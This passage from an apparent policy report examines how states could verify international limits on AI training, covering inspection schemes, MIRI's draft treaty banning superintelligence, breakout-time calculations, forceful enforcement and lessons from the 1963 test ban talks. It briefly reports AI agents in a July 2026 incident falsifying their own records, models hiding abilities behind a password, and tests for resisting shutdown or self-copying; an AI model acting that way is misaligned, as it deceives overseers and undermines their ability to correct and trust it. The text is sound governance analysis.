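Both countries learn whether the run passed, and the neutral data centre deletes the company's files. Parts of the inspectors' tests can also stay secret, because a company that knew every question could train its model to pass. But the company would want to know that a supposed safety test was not being used to steal its model. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side examine the other's code and run further tests on any parts that remain hidden.

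If the computers' result was unclear, the two countries could call in human assessors, who would see only what the company agreed to show them and report a yes or no. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider restricting what they do afterwards. A moderate version would ban them from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. An extreme version would have them live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would rarely be workable.

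### What a pass would leave open

A passed test is most useful if it comes before the danger. Before training, inspectors have only the plan, which may not show what the model will be able to do. During training, they can test unfinished versions, but the tests have to be quick and automatic. After training, they have nearly all the evidence, but the model already exists. If the check in the example took another 30 days, a company that had broken the limit would have its forbidden model for a month before inspectors found out.

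Harack and colleagues see some benefit in delaying inspections, because a government may accept them more readily once its secrets have lost some value. Delay makes sense for most rules, but a state that feared an irreversible harm would need checks before and during training. One solution is to lock the hardware until inspectors have approved the training plan. Reliable licensing systems for chips do not yet exist, and a lock would stop only the plans that inspectors could recognise as dangerous.

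More fundamentally, the scheme cannot fully check a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send information out or bring it in. Harack and colleagues warn that this may create unsolvable problems. Companies increasingly want agents that use such tools. A treaty might require companies to train models inside a closed system, but this would restrict ordinary products as well as dangerous ones.

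The records might also be authentic and still misleading. Some of the agents in the July 2026 incident falsified entries in their own records. A separate device on the network could expose changes that an agent made later, but it would also preserve any entry that was false when the agent wrote it. Similarly, a model might hide an ability during a test and use it only when someone supplied a password.

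Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared runs. A cheat could split one large run into 1,000 small jobs and scatter them among ordinary customers' work. If inspectors examined a random 1% of all jobs, they would pick ten of the 1,000 on average, and almost certainly at least one. To recognise a fragment as part of a larger run, they would need to examine its code and data as well as its size.

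Inspectors could begin looking for hidden data centres by accounting for chips. Suppose sales records show that a country has bought a million chips and inspectors can find 98% of them. The missing 20,000 would be enough for two runs like the one in the example. Some of these chips may have broken, but the inspectors would need much better records, or other evidence, to rule out a secret project. A country that made its own chips in secret would be harder still to check. Satellite pictures, electricity records and spies could help, and Harack and colleagues think states will need them to catch incomplete declarations.

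### Six approaches

No single check covers all these gaps, so Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Their paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. They think each layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

| Approach | How it works | Readiness and main weakness |
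|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common, but security problems remain and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
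| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors compare the declared work with the chips' total activity and repeat parts of it | Engineers could add these to existing chips, but technical problems remain and inspectors need trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready, but they depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Fairly simple, but people may lie successfully |
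| National intelligence | States spy on each other's projects | Already in use, but other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

The sensors could expose extra work in a declared data centre. If the company in the example declared a run of 60 days but its chips were busy for 90, about 10²⁵ FLOP would be unexplained. But a power meter can show that chips were running but not what they were computing. The UN Board makes the same point about devices that measure power and the volume of data between chips. To learn what the chips were computing, inspectors would have to examine the code and data or repeat part of the calculation.

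Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical approaches until engineers make substantial progress. For example, researchers still need a way to prove from the traffic a network tap records that a cluster of chips did only the declared work. The approaches that rely on people could offer some assurance much sooner.

Harack and colleagues also think that states could set up personnel checks comparatively quickly, but they would not base an agreement on them, because people can be unreliable and may reveal unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues are also unsure how well such checks would work, so the two groups' views are closer than they may appear. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of them would. With 20 people, the chance would be about 18%. Whistleblowers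 are therefore most useful against projects with many staff, and may become less useful if AI takes over more of the research.

### How long the work would take

Harack and colleagues give several estimates of build time, and the UN Board reports the range of opinion among experts.

| Task | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design, build and install new devices outside the chips | Perhaps as little as several months | Harack and colleagues |
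| Cover a few important data centres in a crash programme | About one year | Harack and colleagues |
| Cover more computing power with stronger checks | One to three years of intense effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Build new checks into AI chips and replace enough old ones | Several years | Harack and colleagues |
| Produce useful hardware checks between states at scale | From two years to never | UN Scientific Advisory Board |

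The UN range for the work runs from an optimistic cost of tens of millions of dollars, less than developers already spend on training a single large model, to "total impossibility". The Board attributes this range to a lack of consensus about whether hardware checks could be good enough for rival states to use against each other.

Part of the disagreement may be about how secure the checks must be. Engineers could install a device that works well against a careless company long before they could build one that withstands a determined intelligence service. The UN Board thinks that confidential computing already makes some verification possible but is probably not secure against everything a state could do. Baker and colleagues, who give no dates in their summary, likewise say that confidence depends on progress in research and equipment.

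New features inside AI chips are especially slow to introduce. Chipmakers guard their designs, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished leading chip without destroying it, so a country that bought the chips might suspect a hidden back door. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer to put any new functions in simpler devices outside the chips.

The Oxford report's estimate of one to three years looks optimistic. The report says that experts know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and that achieving such security would take years of sustained work. It also says it is not yet fully clear that anyone can build the neutral data centre the scheme needs. One to three years might be enough to install most of the equipment, but rival governments may not trust it with their most valuable secrets by then.

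The three documents are also less independent than they appear. Brundage worked on both research reports, and he, Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the expert discussion that informed the UN brief. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. Stronger evidence would be a working system that outside experts had tried and failed to cheat. To get it, Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attacks on the prototypes.

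The estimates start from the day governments begin serious work and exclude the time needed to negotiate. States took decades to solve the verification problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and specialists had worked on checking nuclear weapons for many years before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A government that waited for a warning about superintelligence, and got it one year ahead, could at best hope to cover a few data centres, and only if an agreement was already in place.

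Governments could do some of the preparation alone. Harack and colleagues suggest that they keep better records of advanced chips and the machines that make them, develop their own tests for AI models, and build AI data centres away from secret military sites. Inspectors could then visit the data centres without seeing those sites. These steps would help with many possible agreements and would not commit anyone to a halt.

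### Which danger each check addresses

A limit on training could address both dangers, because if no state can train a superintelligence, no state can lose control of one or use one to dominate its rivals. The limit would have to stop the systems that pose these dangers, and it would not restrict military uses of models that already exist.

Tests of a model's behaviour mainly address loss of control. Inspectors might test whether a model resists shutdown or tries to copy itself, although it might behave differently if it detected the test. Passing these tests would not reassure a rival military, because a model that obeyed every order would be safer for its owner but also more useful in a war.

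Harack and colleagues are less confident about emergency systems, which would detect an AI system acting dangerously and help states stop it. Detection would rely on much the same equipment as the checks on training. But other countries might use such a system to pause a state's AI during a war. Barnett and Scher similarly fear that someone could abuse an off switch.

Checks on how people use finished models could address the military danger more directly. A model that did the work of a million programmers would probably run in data centres, where inspectors could examine a random sample of its work. This could be expensive, since METR's review of the July incident used about $300 of computing credits per record. An army would also be reluctant to let even a computer examine its war plans.

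Harack and colleagues suggest that armies use small data centres in shipping containers. Both countries would inspect each container, and its owner would then move it to a secret location, where it would keep sending reports that its work was within the rules and that nobody had opened it. The proposal is speculative, and the reports might reveal the location. For example, a rival could set off a minor earthquake and work out where the container was from the exact time its sensors detected the tremor. Better shielding and less precise sensors would reduce the risk.

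The containers could also help separate AI development from its military use. States might agree to train models only in large data centres at known locations, and to use the hidden containers only to run finished models. If a state then left the agreement, its rivals could attack the sites where it was building more powerful AI, but it would keep some of the AI its armed forces relied on. The rivals would have less reason to strike first because they could not expect to disarm it. Like MAIM, this arrangement would leave training sites exposed to attack, but it would add agreed rules and inspections.

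AI inside weapons is the hardest case to verify. A state could try to prove that the AI in a drone has no access to the trigger, or that the drone's computer is too weak to let the drone operate alone. But this could reveal details of the design, and an enemy could use almost any of them to find a way to defeat the weapon. The state could instead prove that it had installed an approved model, but it might change the software after the inspectors left. Or it could keep sealed records of how it used the weapon and submit them later, perhaps years after a war. Harack and colleagues think this could deter some abuses and help strengthen legal norms. But the records would come too late to help a country that had already lost its means of retaliation.

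Under a treaty against decisive military advantage, states could limit the training of more capable models and separately count satellites and interceptors, as Pimpale suggests. Inspectors might not need to examine every drone's software, but to catch a software breakthrough they would also have to check the data centres where a state developed and ran it.

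## The draft agreement to prohibit superintelligence (2025)

Harack and colleagues worked out which rules inspectors could check and left governments to choose among them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that forbids superintelligence. Its four drafters, who include Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think may take decades. The off switch, by contrast, would only preserve the option to postpone it.

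### A ban on something nobody has seen

Under Article I, each member state promises not to develop, deploy or seek superintelligence, and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could hardly test for this, because only the destruction of humanity would be conclusive proof. The draft therefore treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended or what the model could do.

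Members would also have to prevent work that brings superintelligence materially closer, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies and a developer might cross it by accident. This goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear states promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons. That treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would be too dangerous with superintelligence.

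### Two governments in charge

The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, initially the only members of its Executive Council. The two would decide by consensus, and their amendments would apply to every coalition member. A technical body would track chips and oversee training. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

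*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, had a council of 15 states that decided most questions by majority vote. The newer design reflects who leads in AI, and two governments may find it easier to agree than fifteen. But the newer council must approve each challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, by consensus. As drafted, this means the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. In the earlier version, a majority of the 15 states could have ordered one.

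The veto matters most for sites that a government has hidden, because inspectors would already be present at declared data centres. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on each country's own intelligence services for these sites, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. Relying on intelligence services may be realistic, but the two countries can already spy on each other without a treaty.

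### The limits on training and chips

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Other training | Above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Other training | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s in one group | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

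Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that amount. The treaty would therefore forbid developers to train new general-purpose models on the scale of many that people already use, though people could keep using the old ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they describe the numbers as best guesses. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety tests.

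Within 120 days, each government would have to register every group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). The register would give the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would announce transfers two weeks ahead, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, but some would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

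Finding all the chips would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, where ordinary sales records may not show who has them. Their own timetable allows two years to find the smallest groups of chips covered by the rules, but the treaty allows 120 days.

### From the limits to a breakout time

The chip limit and the training limit together determine how long a cheat would need. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which means that the chips achieve half their theoretical speed. Sixteen chips would then do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the time to reach the forbidden amount of training would be

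10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

With 16-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, it would take four years. The owner of the largest undeclared group of chips the treaty allows would therefore need at least two years to break the training limit. That gives inspectors a long time to notice, but only if they have found all the larger groups. The next table uses the same assumptions.

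| H100s in the group | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When inspectors should have found the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The dates in the last column roughly match the breakout times. If someone began a forbidden run on 1,000 chips the day the treaty took effect, inspectors should find the chips by day 10, two days before the run could finish. There is no such margin for the largest data centres, so inspectors would have to be there from the start.

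A cheater might also link many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft counts linked chips as one group, but inspectors would have to discover the link.

All these times are for carrying out an illegal training run, which would not necessarily produce a superintelligence. Dozens of models have been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none is known to be superintelligent. If superintelligence took 10²⁷ FLOP, 16 chips would need 2,000 years, but 100,000 chips would need only 117 days. With today's methods, then, a government that seized its own declared data centres would be a much greater danger than a small hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a government might move too fast for others to stop it. If states instead destroyed the chips and closed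 the factories, breakout might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Better algorithms shorten breakout time even if the number of chips stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.3 × 10²³ next year, and 16 chips could train it in eight months instead of two years. After three years of such progress, they would need 27 days. A violator who waited a year before starting would therefore finish in 20 months, four months sooner than by starting now with today's methods.

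To keep the two-year margin, governments would have to lower the limit on undeclared chips from 16 to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, according to MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft, so after four or five years inspectors would have to monitor homes. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be feasible and think it would be wrong. Progress may also be faster than the 2024 estimate. MIRI's team suggested in December 2025 that the rate might be 60-fold a year, which would shrink the two-year margin to 12 days after one year.

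Sudden improvements are harder to plan for. The transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly matter.

This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, although they call that "normally a bad idea". They would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear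 weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out.

### Why research is harder to verify

A large group of chips is hard to hide, but a new training method may fit in a short file, and a few people with ordinary computers might be able to discover it. Inspectors would also have to judge what the work was for, because a cheaper way to train a medical model might work for every other model too.

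The draft therefore relies mainly on watching people. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to make this plausible. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more have at least basic technical knowledge. A small secret group would also be less likely than a big one to include a whistleblower.

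Inspectors would have one indirect way to catch forbidden research. Developers whose training runs needed approval could use only methods on an official list, so a new method in their code would show that somebody had done restricted research. Developers could evade this check by using the new method only in hidden training runs.

AI systems can do research too. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement may already be out of date, since developers reportedly use AI to write most of their new code. If so, inspectors would also have to monitor what models are used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive.

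### Leaving the treaty

A member could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, a condition taken from older arms-control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. After it withdrew, other states could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

These terms would work only if the withdrawing state did not want superintelligence, since a state that did would keep its chips and ignore the notice period. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft. Such switches would make withdrawal less dangerous,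 but each government would worry that the other might use them in a war.

### Enforcement by force

The draft's penalties start with closer monitoring, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Article XII would let any member sabotage an AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The target could be a member or a non-member. An attacker would need credible evidence that the target was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions, and not to treat it as aggression.

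This could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Countries outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating, and a member whose data centres were attacked might break its own promise. Each attacker would also judge the evidence for itself, and the Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the article's wording is "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute whether this permits striking first.

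MIRI replies that governments that understood the danger might attack even without a treaty, and that the treaty would give them alternatives. An accused state would have five days to explain itself, and inspections might show the suspicion was false. Hendrycks and Khoja defended MAIM similarly, arguing that attacks might happen anyway and that rules would make them less dangerous. The reply is reasonable, but a treaty that declares some attacks lawful may also make leaders more willing to order them.

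Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack on Iran, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the leading developers of AI, do. The threat of force is therefore least believable against the states best able to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues consider the creation of one superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Suppose a government accepts this and believes that attacking a suspected project has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Suppose the project has a 50% chance of being a real attempt, a real attempt has a 20% chance of success, and an attack would prevent half of those successes. Attacking would then lower the chance of a superintelligence by 50% × 20% × 50%, or five percentage points, which only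 matches the risk of war. The reduction would be nine points if inspections had raised the government's confidence that the attempt was real to 90%, but only one point if they had lowered it to 10%, in which case the government should not attack.

### The calls for prohibition

The draft appeared a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Another signatory,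 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the statement was a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement. Scher and colleagues present their treaty, in a 2026 conference paper, as an example of how governments could implement the statement. But the statement does not mention thresholds, inspectors or air strikes, so signing it does not imply support for the treaty.

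Some politicians have since called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, accepts that superintelligence tempts military powers because it could give them a decisive advantage. But he argues that they would endanger themselves, because they might lose control of the AI in their own armed forces. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers have urged the prime minister to support such measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026).

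Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued for one in two essays in September 2026. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he rejects the proposal by the heads of several AI companies to "pace" development, because slower development would still lead to superintelligence. He wants the United States to seek agreements with other countries while work on other AI for defence and the economy continues. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urges governments not to wait for another warning.

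Miotti's ban sounds much narrower than MIRI's treaty, but it would be hard to keep narrow. Inspectors could not enforce a ban on superintelligence alone, and rivals could not verify it, without a way to tell in advance which projects would lead to superintelligence. No one has found such a test yet, so MIRI's treaty would forbid a wide range of work that might be harmless.

### The case against

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no agreed technical or legal definition, so a ban would stop AI models from improving at all. MIRI's treaty is designed to come close to doing this for general-purpose models. The main disagreement is over whether the danger justifies that restriction.

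A halt could mean losing large benefits. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's call for a treaty, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also quickly design a vaccine, and AI might help against asteroids or power grid collapses. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep today's AI and develop safe specialised systems, which might include some for vaccine research. They also think that defences will sometimes come too late, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness before defenders have fixed them all. That is a reason to fear more capable AI, but it does not show that a halt would prevent more deaths than it caused.

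Governments might also abuse the treaty, which would let them track researchers, concentrate chips in a few places and decide which ideas people may publish. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Their comparison is persuasive only if such a system is likely to arrive fairly soon. If it is a century away, people would live under the restrictions for decades before the danger arose. Scher and colleagues offer less of a reply to countries that would have no vote while the United States and China ran the world's AI policy.

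Raus also thinks that China would ignore a ban and that the United States would be restricting only itself. This is a strong objection to a purely American ban. Scher and colleagues agree that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They estimate that if both countries paused, someone elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years unless the two enforced the pause worldwide. The treaty therefore denies AI chips and chipmaking machines to states that stay outside, while members can buy chips under supervision. This pressure would be less effective if China stayed out, because its own chip industry is growing.

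Scher and colleagues reply to those who doubt the danger that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that nuclear regulators act on much smaller risks. But many critics do not accept that the chance is as high as 10%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which the drafters cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave less. Raus thinks governments can deal with most harms by applying existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft. Those laws can punish a company after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but punishment would be no use after a permanent loss of control.

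A halt is also much harder to justify than preparation for one. Suppose a halt cost 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion a year, for 20 years. By the earlier rule, a government that capped the possible harm at $100 trillion should support the halt only if the chance of disaster, multiplied by the share of the harm that the halt would avert, exceeded 20%, so even a 10% chance of disaster would be too low. For a government that valued the harm of extinction at 50 years of world output, or about $5,000 trillion, the threshold would be only 0.4%. A 1% chance of disaster would meet it if the halt averted 40% of the harm. Governments that gave the same odds of disaster could therefore disagree about the treaty because they valued the harm differently.

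### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to adopt their treaty, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They warn that delay could make the treaty less effective, as chips spread and algorithms improve. MIRI's summary suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change governments' minds quickly.

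Events in 2026 partly tested this idea. After the Hugging Face attack, legislators in London and Washington proposed bans. In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and now leads AI at Meta, warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, and asked the industry to change course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to ban superintelligence. None of these was an offer by a government to stop its own developers.

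The drafters therefore describe a gradual route. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, banks or hospitals, and would begin to track chips at home. Next they would set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other where their data centres are, and announce large training runs in advance. Only then would they negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how the other side used its chips.

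## Whether rivals would accept inspection: the 1963 test ban talks and the US-China talks of 2026

Governments can refuse inspections even when a workable method exists. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, the United States was asking for seven, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

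### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators discussed inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. A site visit might settle the matter, but it might expose unrelated military secrets. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and about the wording of the treaty. Mark Daley, in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, treats the episode as a lesson for anyone designing limits on AI. He points out that neither side's proposed number of inspections came from a scientist, and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept.

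An example with invented figures shows why four extra visits could matter. Suppose a country secretly carries out five tests a year, and inspectors choose at random which unclear tremors to visit. The table gives the chance that they visit at least one of the five test sites.

| Unclear tremors a year, including the tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
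| 50 | 28% | 55% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

In the earlier example of a government tempted to cheat on an AI agreement, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter it. With 50 unclear tremors, three inspections would be too few to reach that chance, and seven would be more than enough. But seven visits would also give the inspectors more chances to spy. If each visit had an independent 5% chance of exposing an important secret, the yearly risk of at least one exposure would rise from 14% with three visits to 30% with seven.

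Better seismographs could have helped more than extra inspections. If they had cut the number of unclear tremors from 50 to 20, three inspections would have worked better than seven with the old instruments. A government that dislikes foreign inspectors therefore has a reason to help its rivals improve their instruments.

The 1963 treaty was still useful because it ended most of the radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, although both countries went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty on the same pattern might cover big commercial data centres and leave out secret military ones. That could prevent some accidents, but it would do little to reassure a government whose main fear was a secret military project. An underground test improved an arsenal that the other side could already deter, whereas a single hidden superintelligence might be enough to cause a permanent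 loss of control or give one side a decisive military advantage.

### Informative enough and safe enough

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this difficulty to explain why arms control in general is so rare. In their 2020 model, which Daley summarises, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying. But the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

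Suppose a state can offer its rival three levels of inspection, with these invented results.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of exposing a major secret |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 5% |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% |
| Thorough | 70% | 30% |

If the rival insists on at least a 40% chance of catching a cheat, and the host accepts at most a 10% chance of losing a secret, they can agree on moderate inspection, but if the rival insists on 50%, they cannot agree on any level of inspection. They can fail to agree even when both would prefer restraint to a race and neither intends to cheat.

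In a real treaty each state would be both host and inspector, and outsiders would not know its true limits. A government may ask for more visits than it needs, or offer fewer than it could tolerate, to get a better bargain. Fearon gave such bluffing as one reason states fail to reach settlements that would suit them both. Three and seven were stated positions, and the limits that Khrushchev and President Kennedy would have accepted may have been closer together.

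The problem is worst when monitoring from outside is not enough and inspectors have to enter sites that mix forbidden and permitted work. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and has one obvious use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and may sit in a building full of commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspectorate, partly for this reason and partly because governments quarrelled over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

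Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. They are fairly easy to find, like the silo, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency at different times. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. A rival could learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

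### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley accepts that satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can reveal more about compliance with less intrusion, but he thinks people forget that the same analysis can also extract more secrets. Even if inspectors received only a daily "yes" or "no" on whether a data centre had a large run in progress, a year of answers would show when each run started and stopped. A rival that combined those answers with satellite pictures, electricity use, job advertisements and research papers might work out when the next model was due. It could also keep the data and study them again five years later with better AI.

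The earlier table shows how this could ruin an agreement. Suppose better AI raises the chance that moderate inspection catches a cheat from 40% to 60%, but also raises the chance that it exposes a major secret from 10% to 25%. For light inspection, the chance of catching a cheat rises from 20% to 30%, and the chance of exposing a major secret rises from 5% to 15%. If the two states kept their earlier demands, they could no longer agree on any level of inspection, even though every level had become better at catching cheats. If the host also demanded extra protection, the inspectors might lose their gains in detection. Opponents at home could then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspection.

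Daley therefore wants checks that separate information about compliance from everything else, and that let the host confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability". In the example, a filter that kept the risk to secrets at 10% while detection rose to 60% would make agreement easier. The privacy-preserving checks that Harack and colleagues describe have the same purpose. Daley says it is still conjecture whether such a filter could withstand a hostile state, and his caution seems right, since no two rival states have tried one.

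### A warning instead of a limit

Daley also suggests a less demanding agreement. In his example, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other side monitor it. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip counts and could request access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what would be a serious breach and what would follow. The arrangement would give each government warning of what the other was doing, but would not limit how capable either's AI could become.

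Such a warning could prevent some panic. A government that learns of a rival's project three months before it finishes may still have time to investigate, negotiate or improve its defences, while one that learns of it only after the system is finished may think it has to act immediately. But a warning does not prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Two governments could honestly declare every training run and still race each other to a system that neither could control.

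Warning is also less attractive to a state that expects to win. Daley thinks both sides would want it only if neither believed that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. If the state in the lead did believe this, agreeing to warning would give its rival time to respond.

For example, suppose American leaders value a lasting monopoly at 100 and a warning from China at 15, and think that warning China in return would halve their chance of a monopoly. If they put that chance at 20% without the arrangement, they would lose 10 by joining, which is less than the warning is worth to them, so they should join. If they put it at 50%, they would lose 25 and should refuse. The loss equals the value of the warning when the chance is 30%. This example leaves out loss of control. A leader who feared his own country's project would have more reason to accept a pause that also bound its rival.

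The prospect of decisive military advantage is therefore an obstacle to agreement as well as a reason for it. Pimpale's objection is similar, that the side in the lead would reject limits that benefited only its rivals. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike suggest a possible answer, since a government persuaded that no lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence would have less to lose by telling its rivals what it was doing.

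### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They say that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind in both AI models and chips and so gains if everyone else slows down.

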